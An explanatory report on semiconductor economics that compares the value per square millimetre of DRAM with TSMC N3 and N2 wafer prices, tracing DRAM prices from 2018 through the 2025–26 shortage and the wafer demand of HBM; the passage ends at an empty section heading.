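# How DRAM Came to Sell for More per Square Millimetre than TSMC's N2 Silicon (September 2026)

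## How DRAM and logic silicon are measured and priced

On 20 September 2026 the analyst Kurnal Insights published a chart that valued recent DRAM, the working memory of computers, at $0.654 per square millimetre. It estimated the price of N2, one of the most advanced processes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses to make processors, at $0.424, so DRAM was worth about 1.5 times as much for the same area.

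Two days later, Shilov (2026) published the chart in Tom's Hardware, in *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips*. The word "expensive" could mislead, and Schräer (2026), in *DRAM-Silizium wird wertvoller als moderne Compute-Chips*, warned that the figures do not mean a DRAM chip now costs more to make than a processor. The DRAM figure is what the memory on a piece of silicon could sell for, while the TSMC figure is an assumed charge for processing a wafer. Judging the comparison requires knowing how the industry measures silicon and who sells what to whom.

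### Wafers, dies and generations

Chipmakers build memory chips and logic chips (the ones that compute, such as processors and AI accelerators) on the same kind of wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across with an area of about 70,686 mm² (π × 150²). After processing the wafer, the maker cuts it into rectangles called dies. DRAM dies are small. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025), a set of measurements from the teardown firm TechInsights, lists a Samsung DRAM die of 6.55 by 5.60 mm. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives about 1,900 dies, but fewer fit because rectangles do not fill a circle.

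Yield is the share of a wafer's dies that work and the maker can sell. If a wafer holds 1,000 dies and 900 of them work, the yield is 90 per cent. A modern chip goes through more than a thousand process and measurement steps, and according to Micron, one of the three large DRAM makers, chipmakers cannot go back to fix a defect from an earlier step because later layers bury it.

Buyers of DRAM pay for storage. Each memory cell has a capacitor, which holds a small charge representing one bit, and a transistor, which controls access to it (Patel, Koch and Tanj, *The Memory Wall*, 2024). The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. The industry measures capacity in gigabits (Gb), with eight gigabits to a gigabyte, and 16 Gb is a common size for a single die.

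Bit density is the number of gigabits per square millimetre of die. It counts the area of the whole die, including the amplifiers that detect the cells' faint charges and the circuits that move data on and off the chip. Choe gives the size of one Samsung cell as 0.00123 µm², so all the cells of the 16 Gb die together cover only about 21 mm² of its 36.68 mm², or a little under 60%.

Makers raise density by moving to a new process generation, or node, which is a set of manufacturing steps that produces smaller circuits. The recent DRAM generations are, in order, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ. It explains that a DRAM generation's name usually comes from the half-pitch of the memory array, which is half the distance at which the array's pattern repeats. All these generations belong to a "10 nm class", in which the half-pitch can be anywhere from 10 to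 19 nm. The letter indicates only the order of the generations, and feature sizes within one generation differ slightly between makers. Choe measured a feature size of 12.5 nm in Samsung's 1b, 12.6 nm in SK hynix's and 13.1 nm in Micron's.

Logic node names no longer have even this loose tie to a physical dimension. Until the mid-1990s a node number matched both the length of a transistor's gate and the half-pitch of the metal wiring, which were about equal. The two dimensions then diverged. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* gives the example of Intel's 22 nm process of 2011, whose transistors had 26 nm gates and a half-pitch of 40 nm. Transistors of the 7 nm generation had 15 nm gates, and nothing in such a chip actually measured 7 nm, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*. H.-S. Philip Wong, then head of corporate research at TSMC, conceded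 in a conference talk reported by DV Hardware that today "these numbers are just numbers", and compared them to the model names of cars.

N2 and N3 are product names for TSMC's 2-nanometre-class and 3-nanometre-class processes, so comparing 12.5 nm with 2 nm does not show that 1b DRAM is six times coarser. Samsung's 1b die repeats its bitlines, the wires that run along the columns of cells, every 37.6 nm. Moore cites an industry roadmap that gives a wiring pitch of 36 nm for logic of the 5 nm generation. The layouts differ too much to rank the two technologies by these pitches alone, but the similar figures show that the names are a poor guide to feature size. Area is a safer common unit because a square millimetre is the same size for every process.

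### A product and a service

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron design their DRAM, make it in their own factories and sell the finished chips. There were more than 20 DRAM producers in the mid-1990s, but these three held over 95 per cent of the market in 2024, according to Patel, Koch and Tanj. DRAM is a commodity made to common standards, so a buyer of 16 Gb chips of DDR5, the current type for PCs and servers, can often get them from any of the three. The trade therefore quotes DRAM prices in dollars per gigabit. Gurtej Singh Sandhu, a senior fellow at Micron, told Moore that cost per bit was still the most important metric for memory.

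Buyers pay for capacity, regardless of how much silicon the maker used to provide it. By Choe's measurements, SK hynix fits 16 Gb of DDR5 on a die of 37.98 mm², while the Chinese maker CXMT needs 66.99 mm² with a process that Choe ranks alongside the older 1z generation. If the two chips sell for the same price, each square millimetre of the SK hynix die earns about 1.76 times as much. Moving to a newer process has the same effect within one company. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) estimates that a wafer of Samsung's 1c process produces about 70 per cent more bits than a wafer of its 1a process once both have the same share of working dies. At a constant price per gigabit, revenue per wafer rises by the same percentage.

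DRAM prices can be far above or below the cost of production because new factories take years to build, while demand changes from month to month. Most of a DRAM factory's cost is spent before it opens, and Patel, Wang and Xie note that a maker does better to keep it running as long as the chips bring in more than the cash cost of operating it. Prices can therefore fall below full cost in a glut, and they can stay high in a shortage because no maker can quickly add enough supply to bring them down.

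TSMC, by contrast, is a foundry, which makes chips that other companies have designed. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* states that the company sells no semiconductor products under its own name, so that it never competes with its customers. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to its *Company Profile*. The customer owns the design, pays TSMC to process the wafers, and then sells the chips or uses them in its own devices. TSMC also offers related services, including making the masks that carry the circuit pattern and the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. Both N3 and N2 are in volume production, N2 since 2025.

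A foundry's wafer price is thus charged at an early stage of a chip's production. A company that orders a wafer of AI accelerators pays the foundry, bears the loss on dies that do not work, pays for packaging and testing, and has to recover the cost of the design. The accelerator's final price may be many times what the foundry charged for its silicon, and a figure such as $0.424 per square millimetre includes none of the difference. The price of a DRAM chip, by contrast, is charged for the finished product. It has to cover processing, failed dies, packaging, testing and design, and whatever is left is the maker's profit.

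The chart compares DRAM revenue with what TSMC charges its customers to process wafers. Silva relays the same objection from Tom's Hardware in *New DRAM value‑per‑area chart draws attention amid rising memory prices*. A like-for-like comparison would match DRAM revenue with revenue from finished processors, or TSMC's charge with what a DRAM maker would charge to process a wafer to someone else's design. Either would be hard to put together. The chart still has some use, because both kinds of factory offer silicon area, and it is reasonable to ask how much money a square millimetre brings to the company running the factory, provided nobody mistakes that figure for cost or profit.

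### Spot price, contract price and eTT

DRAM has both a contract price and a spot price. The contract price is what a large buyer, such as a PC manufacturer, agrees to pay a DRAM maker for a set quantity over a set period. The spot price is what chips sell for in day-to-day trading. Both are usually taken from the price tracker DRAMeXchange, and any analysis that uses its figures depends on the definitions in its *FAQ*.

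According to the FAQ, which gives no date for the figure, only about 5 to 10 per cent of DRAM output goes to the spot market. The main buyers there are module makers such as Kingston and ADATA, which mount chips on the small circuit boards that plug into a computer. Distributors, brokers and system integrators also trade there. The largest module makers negotiate directly with the DRAM makers and use the spot market to adjust their stocks, so DRAMeXchange's spot quotes come mostly from resales. DRAMeXchange updates these quotes three times a day.

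Contract prices move more slowly. DRAMeXchange surveys buyers and sellers, then publishes contract prices monthly for PC memory and quarterly for mobile memory. The deals vary in length. The FAQ gives a range of two weeks to a month, while Evertiq (2014) reported that the three big makers were seeking to lock in their customers for a quarter at a time, which is still usual among large buyers. DRAMeXchange excludes special deals between a maker and a few strategic customers, so the published contract price may differ from what the largest buyers pay.

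When chips are short, the spot price is normally higher than the contract price, because buyers without enough contracted supply bid for what remains. When makers have too much stock, some sell it on the spot market, at times below cost, and the spot price falls below the contract price. Multiplying the spot price by all the silicon a company produces therefore overstates its revenue in a shortage and understates it in a glut.

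Many spot quotes are for a grade of chip called eTT, short for "effectively tested". Apacer's *What Sets Industrial-Grade DRAM Modules Apart* explains the grades from a module maker's standpoint. Top-grade chips have passed the DRAM maker's full test procedure and carry its brand. eTT chips have passed only a basic test of whether they work, and are sold mainly to module makers, who put their own marks on them. Chips not tested after packaging rank below eTT. Downgraded chips, which come from poor wafers or may have failed a test for a higher grade, rank below those.

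Lower-grade chips are not always much cheaper. In an example from the DDR-400 era, two decades ago, Legit Reviews' *ETT & UTT Memory IC's Explained* gave an average price of $2.57 for an eTT chip and $2.69 for its branded equivalent, a gap of less than 5 per cent. Those prices are too old to indicate the discount in 2026, but they suggest that eTT chips are ordinary merchandise, not scrap. News outlets checked the September 2026 chart against an eTT spot price.

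### The two formulas and the break-even price

For DRAM, the value per area is the price per gigabit times the bit density:

DRAM value per area ($/mm²) = price per Gb × bit density (Gb/mm²)

At $1 per gigabit, a DRAM die's price in dollars per square millimetre is the same number as its density in gigabits per square millimetre. Samsung's 16 Gb die, which measures 36.68 mm², would sell for $16, or $0.436 per square millimetre.

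For a foundry, the value per area is the wafer price divided by the area of the wafer:

Foundry value per area ($/mm²) = wafer price ÷ 70,686 mm²

A wafer at $20,000, the estimate for N3, comes to $0.283 per square millimetre. At $30,000, the estimate for N2, it is $0.424.

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the price per gigabit gives the DRAM price at which a square millimetre of memory is worth exactly as much as a square millimetre of foundry processing:

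Break-even price per Gb = wafer price ÷ (70,686 × bit density)

The denominator is the number of gigabits that would fit on a wafer if working DRAM covered its entire surface. For 1b DRAM at 0.436 Gb/mm², that number is about 30,800, and the break-even price per gigabit is the foundry's wafer price divided by it. For a $20,000 N3 wafer, the break-even price is about $0.65 per gigabit, or $10.40 for a 16 Gb chip. For a $30,000 N2 wafer, it is about $0.97 per gigabit, or $15.60 for the chip. The memory chips on a 16-gigabyte PC module would cost about $83 at the N3 break-even price and $125 at the N2 break-even price.

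The result depends on whose die one takes. The table applies the formula to the 16 Gb dies that Choe measured.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | Break-even with N3, per Gb | Break-even with N2, per Gb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 1b | 36.68 | 0.436 | $0.65 | $0.97 |
| Micron 1b | 36.78 | 0.435 | $0.65 | $0.98 |
| SK hynix 1b | 37.98 | 0.421 | $0.67 | $1.01 |
| CXMT G4 (comparable to 1z) | 66.99 | 0.239 | $1.18 | $1.78 |

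The densities here are 16 gigabits divided by the area of the die. Choe's slide lists 446.67 megabits per square millimetre for Samsung and 435.0 for Micron, but this overstates the gap because the Samsung figure is based on 1,024 megabits to the gigabit and the Micron figure on 1,000.

Among the three big makers, the choice of die shifts the thresholds by less than 4 per cent. The generation matters far more, so applying the thresholds to earlier years is risky. In early 2014 the spot price of a 4 Gb eTT chip fell from $4.05 to $3.52, or from $1.01 to $0.88 per gigabit, according to Evertiq. Those prices are on either side of the N2 threshold, but DRAM silicon of the time held far fewer bits per square millimetre. Choe (2017) found 0.189 Gb/mm² in Samsung's first 10 nm-class DRAM, 32.8 per cent more than in the company's 20 nm generation. This implies about 0.142 Gb/mm² for the older chips,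 a third of the density of 1b. Even at $1.01 per gigabit, a square millimetre of that 20 nm silicon would have been worth $0.14, half the N3 figure.

The calculation also counts the whole wafer as sellable silicon, with no deduction for dies that fail or for the rim, where no complete die fits. It covers only ordinary DRAM, because high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind used beside AI accelerators, takes more silicon per bit and is priced separately.

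The rest of this report compares every DRAM price with two thresholds, $0.65 and $0.97 per gigabit. Both are based on wafer prices that TSMC has not confirmed, which the report examines later. Each $1,000 change in the price of a wafer moves the threshold by a little over three cents per gigabit.

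## Up to mid-2025: cheap DRAM and the first effects of AI memory

In the early 2020s, a square millimetre of DRAM sold for much less than TSMC charged for the same area of its most advanced wafers. At the low point in 2023, it sold for about a sixth as much. In 2018, at the peak of an earlier boom, DRAM had sold for about as much per square millimetre as leading-edge logic, and probably more. The table shows, for each of four dates, the DRAM price, the density of recent dies, the product of the two, and the price of the leading TSMC process then in volume production.

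| Date | DRAM price per Gb | Density (Gb/mm²) | DRAM value per mm² | TSMC wafer price per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2018 | $1.02 | 0.167–0.191 | $0.17–0.19 | $0.13–0.14 (N7) |
| September 2021 | $0.51 | 0.247–0.299 | $0.13–0.15 | $0.23–0.24 (N5) |
| September 2023 | $0.16 | 0.247–0.315 | $0.04–0.05 | $0.28 (N3) |
| March 2025 | $0.27–0.36 | 0.421–0.436 | $0.11–0.16 | $0.25–0.28 (N3) |

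### DRAM silicon against logic, 2018 to 2025

By the third quarter of 2018, DRAM prices had risen for nine quarters in a row. *Stagnant PC DRAM Contract Prices in August* (Wu, 2018) reported an average contract price of $68 for an 8-gigabyte PC module, or $1.06 per gigabit. That price includes the circuit board and assembly, so the price of a single chip is a better measure of what the DRAM itself cost. TrendForce's *Contract Prices Have Started to Drop in PC DRAM Market This October* (2018) gives $7.31 for an 8 Gb chip in October, after module prices had fallen by about 10 per cent. If chip prices fell at the same rate, the chip had cost about $8.15 in the third quarter, or $1.02 per gigabit.

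DRAM then held fewer than half as many bits per unit area as 1b does. Densities in Choe's article for Semiconductor Digest work out at 0.167 Gb/mm² for Micron's 1x generation, 0.189 for Samsung's and 0.191 for SK hynix's. TSMC had just begun mass production of N7, its 7-nanometre-class process. An N7 wafer cost $10,000 in 2018, according to the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes, cited in TweakTown's *TSMC's next-gen 3nm wafer cost are high*. A model from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, gave a similar price, $9,346, for 2020, according to the center's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*.

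On these figures, DRAM was worth 1.2 to 1.5 times as much per area as N7, about the same ratio as in the September 2026 chart. *The Memory Wall* gives a lower peak price for 16 Gb chips, nearly $5 per gigabyte, or about $0.62 per gigabit. That would make 1x DRAM worth $0.10 to $0.12 per square millimetre, a little less than N7. TrendForce's prices are better evidence for the peak because they come from that quarter's contracts for mainstream PC memory, though the average across all kinds of DRAM may well have been lower. On either estimate, leading-edge logic was not worth much more per area than DRAM in 2018.

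Even during the boom that followed the outbreak of Covid-19, DRAM was worth only between half and two-thirds as much per square millimetre as TSMC's leading logic. In September 2021, an 8 Gb chip of DDR4, the standard before DDR5, sold under contract for $4.10, according to *Average fixed transaction DRAM price in Sept bottoms out at $1.30* (Choi, 2023). That was half the 2018 price. Density had risen since then, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM* lists 0.247 to 0.299 Gb/mm² for DDR4 dies of the 1z generation. But TSMC's leading process was now N5, which cost about $16,000 per wafer according to TechSpot's *TSMC reportedly plans to raise 3nm wafer prices 25 percent over 5nm* and $16,988 in the Georgetown model.

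By September 2023 the same 8 Gb chip cost $1.30. DDR5 was somewhat more expensive, at $15.30 for an 8-gigabyte module, or $0.24 per gigabit. At the density of Micron's 1a generation, 0.315 Gb/mm², that is less than $0.08 per square millimetre. An N3 wafer cost $20,000 or slightly more, about $0.28 per square millimetre, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer*. Since 2018 the DRAM price per gigabit had fallen by 84 per cent, density had risen by more than half, and the price of leading-edge logic area had doubled. The 2023 gap therefore came from both a slump in memory prices and a long climb in TSMC's prices. DigiTimes traces that climb back to 2004, when a 90 nm wafer cost $2,000.

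The price of DDR5 chips in early 2025 has to be estimated from module prices, because TrendForce (2025) gave no contract price for the chips alone. On 31 March 2025 it listed an 8-gigabyte DDR5 laptop module at $23, or $0.36 per gigabit. On the same list, an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module cost $16.50, which was $5.70 more than eight 8 Gb DDR4 chips at $1.35 each. Subtracting the same $5.70 from the price of the DDR5 module leaves $0.27 per gigabit. As a check, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reports average revenue from conventional DRAM in 2025 of $0.36 for Samsung and $0.40 for SK hynix. It describes these figures as revenue per bit, but the amounts only make sense per gigabit. Both averages include the last months of the year, when prices were climbing steeply, so a range of $0.27 to $0.36 per gigabit for March looks about right.

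At that price, 1b DRAM was worth roughly 40 to 60 per cent as much per unit area as N3. The lower figure for N3 in the table is based on the $18,000 that Apple paid per wafer, according to Yang and Li in *TSMC's price hikes send Apple A-series wafer costs soaring to US$18,000*. The price of DDR5 had to roughly double to reach the N3 threshold of $0.65 per gigabit.

### Why DRAM was cheap

DRAM prices often failed to stay high even though the market had only three main sellers, because the sellers' products are interchangeable and most of their costs are fixed.

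Suppose a chip costs $2.00 to make, of which $1.20 is its share of the building and machines and $0.80 is materials, power and wages. If the price falls to $1.30, the maker loses $0.70 on every chip it sells, but if it stops production it loses the full $1.20. It therefore keeps the factory running, as do its competitors, and their combined output pushes the price down further. In principle this can go on until the price reaches $0.80.

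In practice makers cut back before then. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM factories run at roughly 95 per cent of capacity in a strong boom and as little as 50 per cent in a severe slump. All three large makers reduced output in 2023. HotHardware's *Memory Chip Makers Still Plan To Hike DRAM Prices* reports that TrendForce expected Samsung's cuts, mainly to DDR4, to deepen to 30 per cent in the fourth quarter. By that time the DDR4 contract price had fallen 68 per cent in two years. The cuts came after nine months in which 8 Gb chips had sold for less than $2.

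Makers also keep moving to newer process generations when demand weakens, which adds bits to a market that already has too many. A maker that delays falls behind its rivals in cost per bit, which is dangerous in a commodity business.

The booms start when a new kind of computer raises demand faster than makers can build factories. In the early 1990s, Windows and other graphical software raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8. DRAM makers were short of capacity after a long slump, and the leading ones soon earned gross margins well above 50 per cent. They and their rivals then all expanded at once. Chipmakers announced about 50 factory projects in 1995 and 1996, and DRAM prices fell by more than 60 per cent as supply overtook demand.

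The boom of 2017 and 2018 was similar, but with demand coming from cloud companies' servers instead of PCs. Wu noted in early September 2018 that buyers expected lower prices in 2019 and were unwilling to build up stocks, so demand weakened just as supply grew. During the pandemic, buyers instead placed double and triple orders for fear of running out, and DRAM makers could not tell how much of the demand was real. According to Patel and colleagues, earlier booms usually peaked and turned within one or two years.

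Whether DRAM or TSMC's leading-edge silicon sells for more per square millimetre can depend on the date of the comparison. The value of DRAM per area can be several times higher at a peak than in the slump that follows, even though the silicon itself has changed little. It fell by about three-quarters between the third quarter of 2018 and September 2023, while TSMC's price for leading-edge area only rose.

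### Slow gains in density

In the decades when DRAM improved fastest, its density doubled every 18 months, or about a hundredfold in ten years. Patel and colleagues estimate that density only about doubled over the most recent decade. Teardowns suggest a slightly larger gain for the best dies. The density of Samsung's dies rose from 0.189 Gb/mm² in the 1x generation to 0.436 in 1b, a factor of 2.3 over four changes of generation.

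DRAM is hard to shrink because of the capacitor that stores each bit. To fit more cells into the same area, makers have to narrow the capacitor, and they have to make it tall so it still holds enough charge. It is now about 1,000 nm tall and tens of nanometres across, so they have to etch a nearly straight hole whose depth approaches 100 times its width, then coat its walls with layers a few nanometres thick. A freshly written capacitor holds about 40,000 electrons. When the chip reads the cell, that charge spreads along the bitline, which dilutes the signal about fivefold, and an amplifier at the end of the line has to detect what is left. Shrinking the cells weakens the signal further, and the amplifiers become less sensitive because they have to shrink too.

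A new memory standard can lower bit density. TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* measured the first 16 Gb DDR5 dies at 0.213 to 0.241 Gb/mm². The densest of them, from Micron, stored slightly fewer bits per unit area than Micron's 16 Gb DDR4 die of the same generation. SK hynix's first version measured 75.21 mm², about twice the area of its later 1b die.

With this slowdown, makers can no longer rely on shrinking cells to meet demand. At the old pace, a factory could produce 59 per cent more bits each year from the same number of wafers. At a doubling per decade, the gain is about 7 per cent a year. If demand for bits grows by 20 per cent a year, makers now have to process about 12 per cent more wafers each year, and once their existing factories are full, they have to build new ones. A single changeover can still give a large jump, as at Samsung, which gets 70 per cent more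 bits per wafer from 1c than from 1a. But those generations are years apart, and a new process usually starts with a low yield.

Falling costs soften the effect of shortages on buyers much less than they used to. Density barely changes over a year or two, so the value of DRAM per square millimetre rises and falls nearly in step with its price per gigabit.

### How HBM uses up wafers

AI accelerators added to the demand on this slow-growing supply. They need to move large amounts of data quickly between memory and processor, and ordinary memory chips have too few connections for that. An LPDDR chip, the type used in phones, has 16 data connections, while a die in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has 256 and a whole stack has 1,024.

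HBM is made from DRAM cells much like those in DDR5, so its manufacture begins on the same production lines. The differences lie in the layout of the die and in what happens after the maker has processed the wafer:

1. The maker sets aside part of each die for through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that pass right through the chip. A stack needs more than 1,200 of them for signals alone, besides those that supply power.
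2. It grinds the dies thin, because the height of the finished stack is limited. Choe lists a die thickness of 56 µm in a Samsung stack of eight dies and 37 µm in a stack of twelve.
3. It places eight or twelve of these dies on top of one another and bonds them so that the vertical wires line up.
4. At the bottom of the stack goes a base die, which holds no main memory. It contains the circuits that connect the stack to the processor.
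5. The stack is then ready to go into the same package as the accelerator, right beside the processor, where short connections save time and energy.

Each of these features uses extra wafer area. The vertical wires and the wider interface take up so much room that an HBM die is about twice the size of a DDR die with the same capacity. Stacking also lowers the yield, because a single bad die or failed bond can spoil the dies around it. If each die had a 97 per cent chance of surviving the process, 78 per cent of eight-die stacks would work, but only 69 per cent of twelve-die stacks would.

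Together these losses determine what the industry calls the trade ratio, which is the wafer area HBM needs divided by the area DDR5 needs for the same number of bits. Micron has put it at about three for HBM3E, the generation that accelerators used in 2025. The illustrative figures above give 2.9 (twice the area divided by a yield of 69 per cent). Worse yields raise the ratio. In 2024 Patel and colleagues described Samsung's HBM yields as "shockingly poor" and partly blamed its use of the older 1a process, while SK hynix had a bonding method that worked.

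### The three-times rule

The trade ratio determines how much more HBM must sell for before it makes better use of a wafer. HBM gets only a third as many gigabits as DDR5 from the same area, so:

DDR5 revenue per mm² = DDR5 price per Gb × DDR5 density

HBM revenue per mm² = HBM price per Gb × DDR5 density ÷ 3

Dividing the second expression by the first cancels out the density, so HBM earns more per square millimetre of wafer than DDR5 only if its price per gigabit is more than three times as high.

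HBM met this condition in the second quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) put the price of HBM3E at more than four times that of DDR5, so a wafer of HBM earned at least a third more than a wafer of DDR5. At the March DDR5 price, HBM was worth at least $0.15 to $0.21 per square millimetre. At exactly four times the DDR5 price, even the memory industry's premium product earned less per square millimetre than TSMC charged for N3.

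Revenue doesn't account for the cost of thinning, bonding and testing the stacks, which DDR5 does not require. If these steps add an amount *c* to the cost of each gigabit, and the wafers themselves cost the same to process, HBM is more profitable only when its price exceeds *c* plus three times the DDR5 price. If DDR5 sells for $0.36 per gigabit and HBM for four times as much, or $1.44, three times the DDR5 price is $1.08, so HBM is more profitable if the extra work costs less than $0.36 per gigabit. TrendForce judged that HBM3E was much more profitable for its makers at the time, though it expected DDR5 to overtake it in early 2026.

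DRAM makers therefore had a strong incentive to move wafers to HBM, and Jishnu and Ansari describe all three large makers as diverting capacity to it for its higher margins. In May 2024, TrendForce forecast that HBM3E would take 35 per cent of the wafers on advanced DRAM processes by the end of that year. At a trade ratio of three, 35 HBM wafers would produce only as many bits as about 12 wafers of DDR5. Together with the other 65 wafers in every 100, they would match the output of about 77 wafers of ordinary DRAM, so the total number of bits would be 23 per cent lower than if all 100 had been used for ordinary DRAM. The supply of ordinary DRAM itself would fall by 35 per cent, in line with the wafers available for it.

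### Memory's share of AI chip spending

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much money was spent on HBM as a result. For each AI chip designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, it listed the parts using financial disclosures, supplier filings and analysts' reports. It sorted the costs into memory, logic dies, advanced packaging and auxiliary components such as power delivery, then multiplied the cost per chip by the estimated number of chips produced each quarter.

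By this method, memory's share of component spending rose from 52 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The share of logic dies slipped from 14 to 13 per cent, and that of packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Total spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Spending on logic dies also grew, from about $3 billion to $7 billion if one applies the quarterly shares to the annual totals.

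The cost of each part is uncertain because contracts are private. If only the cost of memory is in doubt, Epoch AI's range for memory's share of the total is 48 to 56 per cent in early 2024 and 60 to 67 per cent in late 2025, a clear rise. The ranges widen to 42 to 62 per cent and 54 to 73 per cent, and so overlap, if the cost of memory is at one extreme and the costs of all the other parts are at the opposite extreme. But there would be no rise only if the errors also ran in opposite directions in the two periods, which is unlikely because the same method produced both estimates.

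On mid-2025 estimates, HBM earned between about half and nine-tenths as much per square millimetre as TSMC charged for N5 or N3, yet spending on memory for accelerators was nearly five times spending on logic in late 2025. Both figures can be right only if the memory in accelerators used roughly five to nine times as much wafer area as the logic. Most of the money went to memory because accelerators needed so much of it, and they had become a large outlet for DRAM silicon.

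### The market in the first half of 2025

AI memory was slow to affect ordinary DRAM prices. Contract prices were still falling in the first quarter of 2025, when demand was seasonally weak and buyers had ample stocks. DRAMeXchange noted that makers had moved much of their DDR4 capacity to DDR5. They had also returned some HBM capacity to DDR5, partly reversing the shift towards AI memory.

By late March, TechPowerUp (2025) was reporting that demand for HBM, particularly for Nvidia's B200 and B300 accelerators, was making it harder for memory makers to allocate their capacity. Cloud companies were also buying more ordinary servers, which use DDR5, and DDR5 prices were expected to stabilise in the second quarter.

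The first sharp price increase was in the older DDR4. The contract price of an 8 Gb DDR4 chip rose by 22 per cent in April and 27 per cent in May, to $2.10, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Soars 27% in May*. The immediate cause was trade policy, as PC makers built up stocks while the United States suspended newly announced tariffs for 90 days. Even after these increases, DDR4 sold for only $0.26 per gigabit, or $0.06 to $0.08 per square millimetre on a 1z die, about a quarter of the price of N3.

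## September 2025 to August 2026: DRAM prices pass the N3 and N2 levels

DDR5 spot prices passed the N3 threshold in October 2025 and the N2 threshold around the beginning of November. Contract prices reached the N3 threshold in the last quarter of 2025 and passed the N2 threshold in the first quarter of 2026. Kurnal Insights published its chart in September 2026, at least six months after contract prices passed the N2 threshold and more than ten months after spot prices did.

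The table compares the price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip with the N3 threshold of $10.40 and the N2 threshold of $15.60.

| Period | Spot price | Contract price | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.93 | $7–8 | None |
| October 2025 | Rising steeply | $8.70 | N3 (spot) |
| November–December 2025 | About $28 | $10.40–13 | N2 (spot), N3 (contract) |
| First quarter 2026 | Over $40 | $20–21 | N2 (both) |
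| Second quarter 2026 | Roughly stable, then rising | $27–34 | N2 (both) |
| Third quarter 2026 | Rising, then flat in August | $32–33 | N2 (both) |

The contract prices for 2026 are estimates that combine published percentage changes with the few dollar prices available.

### The spot market in autumn 2025

On 22 September 2025 a 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost $6.927 on the spot market, 1.21 per cent more than a month earlier, the Asia Business Daily reported. That was $0.43 per gigabit, two-thirds of the N3 threshold. The price of older DDR4 had already risen much further, and an 8 Gb chip cost $5.868, or $0.73 per gigabit. But DDR4 dies of the 1z generation hold so few bits per unit area that their silicon was worth only about $0.18 to $0.22 per square millimetre.

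The price of DDR5 then quadrupled in about eight weeks. TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025), published on 19 November, put the rise since the start of September at 307 per cent. From a starting price of about $6.85, that is a rise to $28, or $1.74 per gigabit. At this price a square millimetre of 1b DRAM was worth about $0.76, more than the $0.654 in the chart ten months later. TrendForce's phrase, increases "reaching 307%", could also mean that prices rose *to* 307 per cent of their earlier level. The chip would then have cost $21, still well above the N2 threshold.

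If the price rose by the same percentage every day from 22 September to 18 November, it passed $10.40 around 9 October and $15.60 around 25 October. The real dates were probably somewhat later, because the rise sped up. TrendForce recorded a 30 per cent jump in one week in early November, when module makers were rushing to stock up.

Few chips sold at these prices. By mid-November buyers were struggling to keep up and trading volumes were shrinking, and TrendForce advised readers to watch contract prices instead. The spot market handles only a small part of DRAM output, so the November price shows what a desperate buyer would pay for one more chip and is a poor guide to what DRAM makers were earning.

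### Contract prices catch up

DRAM makers had little reason to sign contracts while spot prices were climbing this fast, since a price fixed in October might be far too low by December. In October the large Korean and American makers stopped quoting prices to business customers for a week. By early November Samsung was widely rumoured to have suspended DDR5 contract pricing until mid-November, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Quotes Reportedly Shift to Monthly as Samsung Largely Halts Contracts* (2025).

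The contract price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip was $8.70 in October, or $0.54 per gigabit, according to Fortune figures cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This was still below the N3 threshold of $0.65 per gigabit. TrendForce's *DDR5 Supply Shortfall Drives Prices Higher; 2026 Profits Will Surpass HBM3e*, a summary of contract prices from late 2025, puts DDR5 at exactly that threshold. TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge* gives a higher contract price of $13, up from $7 to $8 in September. It lists these prices for "16GB" of DDR5, but they only make sense for a 16 Gb chip, since a 16-gigabyte module contains eight of those.

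The date of the N3 crossing is therefore the less certain of the two. At $0.65 per gigabit, DRAM matches the price of N3 silicon per square millimetre only if an N3 wafer costs $20,000. A slightly higher wafer price would move the crossing into the new year.

The N2 crossing is more certain. Evertiq (2026) reported TrendForce's estimate that contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) rose 93 to 98 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. That increase would raise the price of a 16 Gb chip from $10.40 to between $20 and $21. Even starting from October's $8.70, the price would reach nearly $17. At $20 a chip, or $1.25 per gigabit, 1b DRAM sells for as much per unit area as a $38,500 foundry wafer, so DRAM would still have passed N2 if TSMC charged a quarter more for N2 than the chart assumes.

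Server memory prices provide a separate check. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, reported that the contract price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module was $927 at the end of the first quarter of 2026, or $1.81 per gigabit of usable capacity. These modules carry extra chips for error correction, often 25% more than the stated capacity requires. Counting those chips lowers the price to about $1.45 per gigabit, still about 50% above the N2 threshold. Buyers and sellers did not agree on $927 until the end of March, and suppliers had charged as much as $1,135 earlier that month.

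The research firm Sigmaintell put the average price of 16 Gb of DRAM at $19.20 in the first quarter and $28.50 in the second. These averages fit the series well, but they are of limited use. Mujtaba notes in *Memory Shortages Have Destroyed The Consumer Segment* that the survey left out DDR5, and does not say whether the prices are spot or contract. The survey is more useful for phone memory. The price of a 12-gigabyte package of LPDDR5X rose from $77.10 to $145.90, or from $0.80 to $1.52 per gigabit. At the density of 1b, phone memory would have passed the N2 threshold a quarter later than DDR5 did.

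### Slower increases from spring 2026

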